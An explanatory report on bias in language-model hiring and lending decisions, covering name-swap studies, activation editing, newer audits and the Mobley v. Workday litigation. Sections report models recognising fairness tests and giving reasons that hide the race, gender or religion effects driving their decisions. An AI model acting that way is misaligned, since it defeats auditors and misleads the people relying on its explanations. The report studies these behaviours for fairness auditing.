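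In 2024 the Court declined to hear a similar case about a selective high school in Fairfax County, Virginia. The appeals court had ruled for the school board, partly because Asian American applicants still won places at a higher rate than others. Justice Samuel Alito objected that a policy can discriminate against a group that continues to do well. The Office of Legal Counsel cited his dissent to support its view of neutral measures.

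The Montgomery County case won't decide whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional, because it concerns a claim of intentional discrimination by a public body. But it could affect employers that consider group totals when choosing models. If the Court makes it easier to infer a racial purpose from a neutral rule and its effects, people disadvantaged by such a choice will have a stronger claim. The ruling might also help applicants from group B argue that an employer kept a harmful criterion because of its effect on them.

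## Experiments on how language models decide about people

An employer choosing between two models needs to know how each one treats people. Researchers usually study this with counterfactual tests, such as name swaps. The results conflict, and newer models behave differently from older ones. Most of these experiments measure unequal treatment, and only a few come close to measuring disparate impact.

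### Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2.0

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, to make decisions about people. They had a language model propose kinds of decision and write a question about each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. "Yes" always had to be the better outcome for that person. They checked 96 questions by hand and kept 70, on subjects including mortgages, parole, organ transplants and refunds.

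They then filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages (from 20 to 100), three genders and five racial groups. This made 135 versions of each question and 9,450 in all. In a second set, they gave the person's age but replaced the stated race and gender with a name that suggested them.

Claude answered yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Let *p* be the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They converted *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps a preference measurable even when nearly everyone gets a "yes". They then used a regression to estimate how much each trait raised or lowered the log-odds compared with a White 60-year-old man. They called this estimate the discrimination score, where zero means no discrimination. With a score of +1, a person with the trait has a 73% chance of a "yes"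 when the man has a 50% chance, and a 98% chance when he has a 95% chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over White people, but treated people over 60 worse than younger ones. The racial effects were much smaller when only a name suggested the person's race, and for Black-associated names the effect was not statistically significant. Rewriting the questions as bullet points, with typos or in emotional language changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Tamkin and colleagues could only guess at the cause, but one possibility was that training meant to counteract racism and sexism had gone too far.

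Simple instructions reduced the effects considerably. When the prompt said that discrimination was illegal, or told Claude to decide as if it had never seen the person's protected traits, the average score fell to about 0.15. A model could get a score of zero by giving everyone the same answer, so the researchers checked how closely the new decisions followed the old ones and found a correlation of about 0.92. A score of 0.15 still raises a 50% chance to nearly 54%, which would affect many people in a large applicant pool.

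### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

Claude 2.0 judged people from a single paragraph, whereas an employer's prompt might contain a full résumé and pages about the company. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in prompts like that. They gave models real résumés under different names, with one of four such instructions. In short prompts, the instructions kept the racial gaps close to zero.

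The gaps returned when the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones when given details about Meta. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

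Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain its direction. An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked in one prompt will work in another.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal activity. As a model reads a file, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model read a new file, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. In simplified form,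 the edit is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the position of the midpoint. After the edit, *v*′ · *u* equals *b* for every file, so the files no longer differ along that direction.

In four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. Before the edit, the models favoured these candidates over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The main practical obstacle is that an employer using a closed model through its developer's interface can't edit the activations and would need the developer to do it.

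### Audits of newer models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) found that names had almost no effect on how current models assessed people. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients by rating them from 1 to 5, giving a yes-or-no decision or ranking four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, which they did because about one in 20 looks significant by chance.

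In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-coded names 0.2 percentage points less often than White-coded ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. They rated Black-coded names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers planted artificial disparities in the patient rankings. The method reliably detected the larger disparities but not the smallest, so it could have missed a modest penalty in the loan and patient rankings.

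Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They also found little or no bias by race or ethnicity, or against Indian surnames associated with particular castes. In lending, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. It found that the models' decisions were fair, although their internal activity was biased.

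Slightly older models favoured women more clearly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which found that the preference for White-coded names disappeared after 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant difference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found that five of seven models approved loans for women 1.5 to 2.8 points more often than for men. Claude Sonnet 4 also approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often.

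Two other studies found disadvantages for women and minorities. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 and several other models for numbers, such as a starting salary for a named lawyer or a fair offer for a named person's bicycle. Across 42 prompts and 168,000 responses from their main model, names associated with Black women had the worst outcomes and those associated with White men the best. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements for six open models. "Agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap. Wording that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-White candidates' scores more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76.

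### Why the results conflict

| Study | Models | How the model learned the person's group | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Stated traits or names | Women, non-White people, younger people |
| Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 and others | Names | White men |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | 14 models, 2023–2026 | Names | White men in the oldest model; later mostly women, and Black applicants or neither race |
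| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, 2024–2025 | Names or colleges | Black and female candidates, in realistic prompts |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Six open models | Mainly stated labels | Men and White candidates, under certain job advertisements |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current models | Names | No clear difference |

The age of the model explains part of the conflict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran the same test on every model. OpenAI's models favoured White-coded names in 2023, slightly favoured Black-coded names in 2024 and showed no significant gap in 2026.

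Salinas and colleagues found that the gaps mostly disappeared when the prompt included a relevant figure, such as the lawyer's previous salary. Without one, the prompt contains little information about the person except the name. A résumé contains much more, so these salary and price gaps probably overstate the gaps that would appear in résumé screening. Basing an offer on a previous salary could also carry forward any discrimination in that salary.

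Explicit labels of a person's group tend to have stronger effects than names, as the test of Claude 2.0 showed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* removed the label from candidates' descriptions and found that it had been the main cause of the gaps. Ordinary résumés rarely include such a label, so these large effects may not appear in normal screening.

Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them to rank four applications that were identical except for the name, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect the matching text rather than recognition of the test. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised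 tests, which mixed applications of different quality. The models mentioned being tested, without being asked, in only 2% of these.

The order of the list mattered about as much as race. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to the largest demographic effect. If an employer listed applicants alphabetically and one group's surnames tended to come earlier, the advantage of being listed first could by itself create a small disparity.

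The most reassuring results for current models come from tests with short prompts, but Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps with long prompts. It is therefore too early to say that newer models would treat names equally in an employer's own system.

### Would a perfect reader have caught the bias?

Karvonen and Marks came close to testing whether a perfectly attentive reader of every response, including the model's written reasoning, would detect bias. They took cases where the models' decisions were biased, searched the reasoning for words about race and gender, and then had GPT-4o read it too. Neither check found any explanation that mentioned race or gender.

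In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision. Its reasoning contained no mention of this, even though the model had been trained specifically to reason before answering.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, researchers changed one sentence about a loan applicant's religion and left the finances alone. Claude Sonnet 4 said the applicant's debt was too high for approval in one version, and that a good credit record outweighed the same debt in the other. Either explanation would satisfy a careful loan officer. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

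xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes brought up a person's background only to call it irrelevant to the loan, so a reader who flagged every mention would raise many false alarms.

These results don't show how often models conceal a bias in general. The method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* discards effects that a model cites, and it missed 6 of the 40 hidden biases the researchers planted. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often diverged from the reasons they gave. A reader who compared the reasons with the résumé could catch some of these mismatches, but couldn't tell from them whether race or sex played a part.

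Even a perfect reader would have noticed very little beyond some of Grok's remarks. The researchers found the biases by comparing decisions on matched files, but an ordinary employer has only one version of each applicant's file.

### What a name swap leaves out

A model can pass every name swap and still have a disparate impact, like the model with the employment-gap rule. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants uses a model that gives credit for an internship in the industry. The model advances 60% of applicants who had one and 20% of the others, regardless of group.

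| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Had an internship | 300 | 100 |
| Advanced, with an internship | 180 | 60 |
| Advanced, without one | 60 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
| Decisions that change when the name changes | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the names has no measured effect on the decisions, but the adverse impact ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Editing race out of the model's activations wouldn't necessarily help, because the model can apply the internship rule without using race.

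If the same model also favoured names from group B and advanced 12 more of its members, it would fail the name-swap test but pass the four-fifths rule, because group B's selection rate would rise to 33% and the ratio to 0.825. That 3-point preference is about as large as the strongest preference for Black-coded names in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. An employer needs both tests because either kind of discrimination can occur without the other, and one can hide the other.

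The name swap also holds the rest of the file fixed, even if earlier discrimination shaped it. Economists call the effect of a person's group on the decision itself direct discrimination. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) developed a way to measure the additional effect of discrimination at earlier stages. In one experiment, they sent fictitious applications to car businesses. Applicants with White names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with Black names when neither had experience, but only 4 points more likely when both did. But Black applicants would have had more trouble getting that experience. Taking this into account, they estimated that the usual name comparison captured only about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring.

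In the second experiment, a language model wrote different recommendation letters for identical résumés depending on whether the name was male or female. Real hiring managers then assessed the applications. They gave men with letters written for men wage estimates 21% higher than those for women with letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters, the difference was no longer significant. Swapping the names on the finished applications would have revealed almost no unequal treatment, because it had happened when the model wrote the letters.

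Legal scholars disagree about whether a name swap can identify disparate treatment. Salinas and colleagues maintain that it can't, because it measures the effect of a name and not of race itself, so they treat a gap between names as a possible disparate impact. The distinction could affect what a claimant has to prove, but an employer would struggle to justify a preference for certain names under either theory, since a name has no bearing on how well someone does a job.

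### Dialect, career gaps and real applicants

Dialect is the clearest example of a disadvantage that a name swap can miss. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether 19 models rated people as hireable. When the models were given short biographies, they rated the person hireable 3.1 percentage points more often if the name was typically Black. The models were also given self-introductions with the same content in either standard English or African American English. They rated the person hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English, and all 19 models showed a gap in that direction.

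Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the bias that auditors most often look for, and have perhaps overcorrected. An auditor who used only names could conclude that these models favour Black applicants. A 2024 study, recounted in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), found a similar split. Models associated African American English with negative traits but described Black people more favourably when the prompt stated their race. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), the dialect bias appeared whether the models judged tweets separately or in pairs.

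The size of the penalty in real hiring is uncertain. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions and wrote many features of the dialect into them, while most applicants write their résumés in standard English. The result is more relevant to chat interviews and informal written answers. A preference for standard English is facially neutral. An employer might justify it for an editor, but much less easily for a warehouse worker.

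A language penalty can also affect people with no connection to that dialect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications 3.3 to 4.4 points more often when they were written in a formal tone. Both models and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Such preferences could disadvantage immigrants, though measuring that would require real borrowers.

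There is less evidence on career gaps. *BiasLab* recorded only the stated opinions of ten models, and for three of them the result depended on the wording. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B leaned towards people with gaps overall, but slightly against them when responding to the statement that people with gaps perform as well as others. A better test would be to take real applications, close the gaps in the dates and measure how each group's selection rate changed.

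*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* provides the most direct measurement of impact. Its four authors work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they compared nine language models with the company's own product, Match Score. They used about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate and a job, with the candidates' self-reported race and gender. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés before any model saw them, and the prompt told the language models not to judge people by protected traits. The researchers counted a candidate as selected if Match Score gave them a score at or above its median, or if a language model gave them a score above that model's median.

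The table gives the selection rates of five racial groups for three of the models.

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |

The lowest racial ratios for the nine language models ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, and eight were below 0.8. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.774, for Native American candidates compared with Asian ones. Its ratio for Black candidates compared with White ones was 0.96, so an audit of those two groups alone would have found little disparity. Combining race and gender lowered the worst ratio for most of the models, and for GPT-4.1 it fell from 0.718 to 0.603.

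Swapping names could not have revealed these disparities because the files contained no names. The models may still have inferred some candidates' race from details such as the colleges they attended, so the results could include hidden unequal treatment as well as disparate impact.

The paper attributes the disparities to "inherent bias" in the language models, but the selection rates alone don't prove that. The candidates had applied for different jobs, and their qualifications may have differed between groups. In legal terms, the ratios are evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim, but they don't settle the question of business necessity.

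Eightfold also had an interest in the comparison. Match Score's lowest racial ratio was 0.957, and it was better than any of the language models at predicting which candidates had succeeded. But Eightfold had trained it on hiring data, while the language models worked from a general prompt. "Success" meant that an employer had taken the candidate further, for example to an interview or an offer. If some of those employers had used Match Score to choose, it was partly predicting its own effect on their decisions. An independent test would need applicants whose progress did not depend on Match Score, and a measure of their job performance.

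## Mobley v. Workday and the liability of the software vendor

Eightfold could test its product on applicants to many employers because a vendor holds records that none of its customers has. *Mobley v. Workday* is a federal lawsuit in California over whether such a vendor can be liable when its screening software disadvantages a protected group. Workday sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. By early December 2026 no court had decided whether its tools discriminate, and the two sides were disputing whether potentially millions of applicants could sue together.

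### The complaint and the 2024 ruling

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that from 2017 onward he applied through Workday's platform for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for, and that every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

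Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. The complaint had not adequately explained why employment law covered a software company or which practice caused a disparity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley filed a second version, and most of the case that continues today rests on Lin's ruling on that version, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

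Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the company that sells the spreadsheet isn't an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The company whose email program delivers the rejections isn't an agent either.

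As Mobley described it, Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others, which goes beyond applying its customers' criteria. Workday advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" on its website. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which made it plausible that no person had read his application.

The employment-gap rule could fall on either side of this line. If the employer writes the rule, the vendor only carries it out, much as the spreadsheet does. If a model learned the rule from past hiring, the vendor's product supplied the criterion, and the employer may not know it exists.

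Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the employer didn't know, it appeared that no one would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as the employer's agent.

Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers.

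Mobley had no selection rates to offer. Lin reasoned instead that Workday was the "common denominator" in his rejections, as if one employer had rejected more than 100 qualified applicants with his traits. That comparison is generous to Mobley because those applicants would have different résumés, while one ordinary weakness in his could explain all of his rejections.

Long runs of rejection are also not very unusual when many people apply for each job. The plaintiffs later cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. With 100 applicants per offer, more than a third would fail that many times. Mobley's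 record was a fair reason to let him seek Workday's data, but it is weak evidence of how Black and White applicants' success rates compare.

### Who controls the software?

An agent normally acts under the control of the person or company it represents, known as the principal. Employers can't inspect the rules inside Workday's models, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor. An earlier decision had protected individual supervisors from being sued as agents, on the reasoning that a liable employer would quickly correct them. Lin answered that Workday's customers didn't appear to have such tight control over its tools. She therefore relied partly on a lack of control that makes it harder to call Workday their agent.

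Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that agency depends on the right to control, even if the principal rarely uses it, and that employers have this right because they can switch features off, override results, audit them or cancel the contract. This is a reasonable reading, but almost anyone who buys software, even a spreadsheet, can stop using it, so the more important question is what the employer has delegated.

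Workday told Fortune (2025) that its recruiting tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers "maintain full control". Full control would help the applicants show that Workday acts under its customers' direction, but if customers make every hiring decision, they haven't delegated any to Workday.

The hardest cases involve tools that only recommend. Chang argues that a vendor is still an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, and that applicants could point to advertising about how much reading time a product saves as evidence. In a January 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold, the applicants' lawyers avoided the agency question by suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people, and a similar California law. According to Chang, they did so partly because Eightfold's product recommends candidates but leaves the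 rejections to recruiters.

The developer of a general-purpose model is further from the hiring decision than a vendor like Workday. On Chang's account, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer hasn't delegated anything to the publisher. A company that hosts a model and charges for each response has a closer relationship with the employer. But if the employer writes the criteria in its own prompt, the developer can say that it supplied only a tool. That argument is weaker when the prompt just asks for the best candidates.

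The federal retreat from disparate impact has not removed the legal basis for agent liability. The EEOC supported Mobley's theory that Workday was liable as an agent in April 2024, then withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. In between, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts may no longer defer to a federal agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. Chang points out that Lin relied on the statute's text and on older cases, so her ruling doesn't depend on the EEOC's support.

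Since October 2025, the definition of "agent" in California's employment discrimination rules has expressly covered work done through automated systems. Chang treats the agreement between Judge Lin, the state's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence for the theory. The evidence is weaker than Chang suggests, because the lawyers were arguing for their client and California finished its definition after Lin had ruled. The theory's next test will come when an appeals court considers it.

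### The age collective and the rulings of 2026

Under federal age discrimination law, people can join a shared lawsuit called a collective action by signing a consent form. On May 16, 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective for people aged 40 and over. Mobley proposed to include everyone of that age who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", Mealey's reported in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

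Preliminary approval, the first of two steps, lets lawyers notify possible members of the collective. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the standard as low, with a stricter review after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Workday asked for a higher standard because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence, but Lin refused (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). Workday also warned that the collective might contain hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread alleged discrimination "is not a basis for denying notice".

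In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to applicants whom employers had screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Workday had called HiredScore a separate product on separate technology. People had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to a press release republished by the radio station KCCR, and more than 15,000 did. Workday's platform processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, so even if each of these people had applied for 100 jobs, their applications would make up less than 1% of the total.

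On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss later additions to the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that California's discrimination law can apply to people outside the state who seek jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens people out through signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. The rule in the example of the 1,000 applicants resembles this allegation, though nobody has proved that Workday's software works that way. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

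Two weeks later, Workday failed to get an immediate appeal on whether age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only existing employees can bring them. If the appeals court for California eventually agrees, the federal age claim could fail regardless of the data.

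### What the three features do

The plaintiffs challenge three features of Workday's software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises how Workday describes them. The last column of the table gives hypothetical ways each feature could produce a disparity.

| Feature | What it does with an application | How a disparity could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the résumé with the job posting | People who describe the same skills in different words score lower |
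| Spotlight | Measures how well the application matches the employer's requisition, its formal request to fill a job | The model gives credit for experience that one group has had less chance to gain |
| Fetch | Finds past applicants and shows them to recruiters | The feature rarely shows recruiters people from one group |

The first two features help sort people who have just applied, so a low score can contribute to a rejection. Fetch can disadvantage people without rejecting them. People whom Fetch passes over receive no letter that an output filter could check or that they could complain about.

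The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could make it favour people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes this, saying that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. If those tests compare selection rates by group among real applicants, their results would be more informative than either side's public statements about how the software works.

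### The fight over class certification

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group, most of whom never have to sign up. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting on the request, gives the number of applications and offers in 2024 but no selection rates by race or sex.

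On November 10, Workday opposed the proposed nationwide classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability, and in a separate filing asked Lin to break up the age collective. A hearing on both filings is set for March 9, 2027.

Workday says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. It argues that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined the age collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

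Workday also disputes the plaintiffs' statistics. It says their expert did not analyse age, because Workday's data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused any disparity. If Workday is right, the missing ages would be a serious problem for an age claim. Dates on résumés might help to estimate applicants' ages. Mobley's shows that he graduated from Morehouse in 1995, but older applicants often leave such dates out.

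Workday points to written statements in which people who joined the case described applying to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. They reported the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or silence. Fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, which supports Workday's claim that its AI never scored many of the applications.

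It is much weaker evidence that the features had no effect. Most job applications fail, and people who sue over rejections will mostly report rejections. A feature could cut a group's selection rate from 10% to 5%, and nearly all of its members would still report rejection or silence. A better test would compare each group's selection rate at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on.

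### One employer or thousands

A small employer that uses Workday may never have enough applicants to distinguish a disparity from chance. Workday could look for disparate impact across the records of thousands of employers, but simply adding those records together can produce a disparity that doesn't exist at any employer.

Suppose two employers use the software. The first advances half of its applicants from each group. The second fills more competitive jobs and advances a tenth from each group.

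| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the first employer | 800 | 200 |
| Advanced by the first employer | 400 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Applied to the second employer | 200 | 800 |
| Advanced by the second employer | 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Overall selection rate | 42% | 18% |

The overall adverse impact ratio is 0.43, although each employer selects the two groups at equal rates. The difference comes entirely from where people applied. Combining the employers' results can also hide a real disparity if one employer's configuration hurts group B and another's helps it.

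An analyst can avoid both mistakes by comparing the groups within each job opening, checking how the results vary between employers, and only then combining them. One opening with ten applicants proves almost nothing, but thousands of small differences in the same direction would be hard to explain by chance. The analyst needs to know which feature scored each application, what the employer did next and which group the applicant belonged to. Workday should have much of the data on scoring and employers' actions, but the dispute over ages suggests that the data on groups may be missing.

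A vendor and an employer also know different things about whether a disparity is justified. The vendor can best see that a score disadvantages a group across many workplaces. But business necessity depends on the job, and the same score might predict performance well for accountants and badly for warehouse workers. The employer knows the job, though it may have too few applicants to notice the disparity. If only one of them were responsible, that party could not find out everything it needed to judge the disparity.

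### The obstacle of Wal-Mart v. Dukes

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) is the leading case on whether such claims can go forward together. Betty Dukes and other women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees, alleging that Wal-Mart paid women less than men and promoted them less often. The company left most of these decisions to local managers at some 3,400 stores. The women argued that so much discretion, within a strong corporate culture, allowed bias to affect pay and promotion at every store.

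The Supreme Court ruled that the women could not sue as one class. Members of a class must share a question whose answer would settle a central issue in every member's claim "in one stroke". The justices held, five to four, that the women shared no such question, because thousands of managers could have had different reasons for their decisions. The national and regional statistics didn't solve this, since a pay gap across a region might come from only a few of its stores. All nine justices agreed that the women had used the wrong type of class action to claim individual back pay.

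Workday designed its argument about configurations to fit this ruling. Thousands of employers with different settings, jobs and recruiters look much like thousands of store managers. Workday can argue that even if a feature has a disparate impact at one employer, that doesn't show what happened at another.

But the best reply also comes from *Dukes*, where the Court said that a class could meet the requirement if an employer had used one biased test to evaluate all of its members. If the same model scores every résumé and customers choose only how to use the score, the model looks more like a shared test than like many managers making their own decisions. If each customer's settings change what the model scores highly, Workday's comparison is stronger. Lin accepted in 2024 that the tools plausibly had a "common component" that discriminated. The plaintiffs now need evidence of it, and they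 need separate evidence for each feature, because a flaw in Candidate Skills Match is not evidence of a flaw in Spotlight.

A court could also certify a class for part of the case. In *McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch* (2012), Black brokers challenged company-wide policies on forming teams and dividing clients' accounts. Local managers had some discretion too, but the appeals court in Chicago let the brokers proceed together on whether the policies had an unjustified disparate impact. Each broker's losses could be decided later. Lin doesn't have to follow that court, and job-relatedness would be harder to settle for thousands of different jobs than for brokers at one firm. Still, the approach would allow a single trial on whether a score disadvantages Black applicants.

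*Dukes* interpreted the rule on class actions, so it doesn't directly govern the age collective, where the standard is whether members are "similarly situated". If Lin breaks up the collective and refuses to certify the classes, the named plaintiffs can still pursue their own claims. The others would have to sue separately, and few people can afford to hire a machine learning expert to dispute one rejection.

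### The same people rejected everywhere

A shared vendor can also cause the same people to be rejected by every employer, a harm that no single employer's selection rates reveal. When many decision-makers use the same system, or systems built from the same components, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls the possible result outcome homogenisation and defines it as the extent to which particular people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. In the paper's tests of models on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous.

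Suppose the 1,000 applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer advances 40% of group A and 25% of group B. In one case, the employers decide independently. In the other, they all use the same model with the same settings, so every applicant gets the same answer from all ten.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by any one employer | 60% | 75% |
| Rejected by all ten, independent decisions | 0.6% | 5.6% |
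| Rejected by all ten, shared model | 60% | 75% |

About 26 of the 1,000 people get no interview anywhere when the employers decide independently, compared with 660 when they use the shared model. Yet every employer's adverse impact ratio is 0.625 in both cases, so even a careful audit of each of the ten employers would not reveal the difference. Detecting it would require following the same applicants from one employer to the next, and the vendor may be the only party with the records to do that. Real employers fall between these extremes, because they look for similar skills even without shared software.

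Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers would have produced agreement only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Answering benchmark questions is different from assessing job applications, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a candidate whom one model underrates will get an independent assessment from another.

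Employers can also lose out when they all adopt the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that their hires can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement. When employers judge candidates separately, one may still recognise a good candidate whom another overlooked.

Nobody has shown that Workday's software shuts people out in this way. If Workday's customers configure the features as differently as it says, and many don't use them, those customers are less likely to reject the same people. Disparate impact law would cover only some of the harm. A person whom every employer rejects because a model misreads an unusual résumé has no disparate impact claim unless the error falls more heavily on a protected group.

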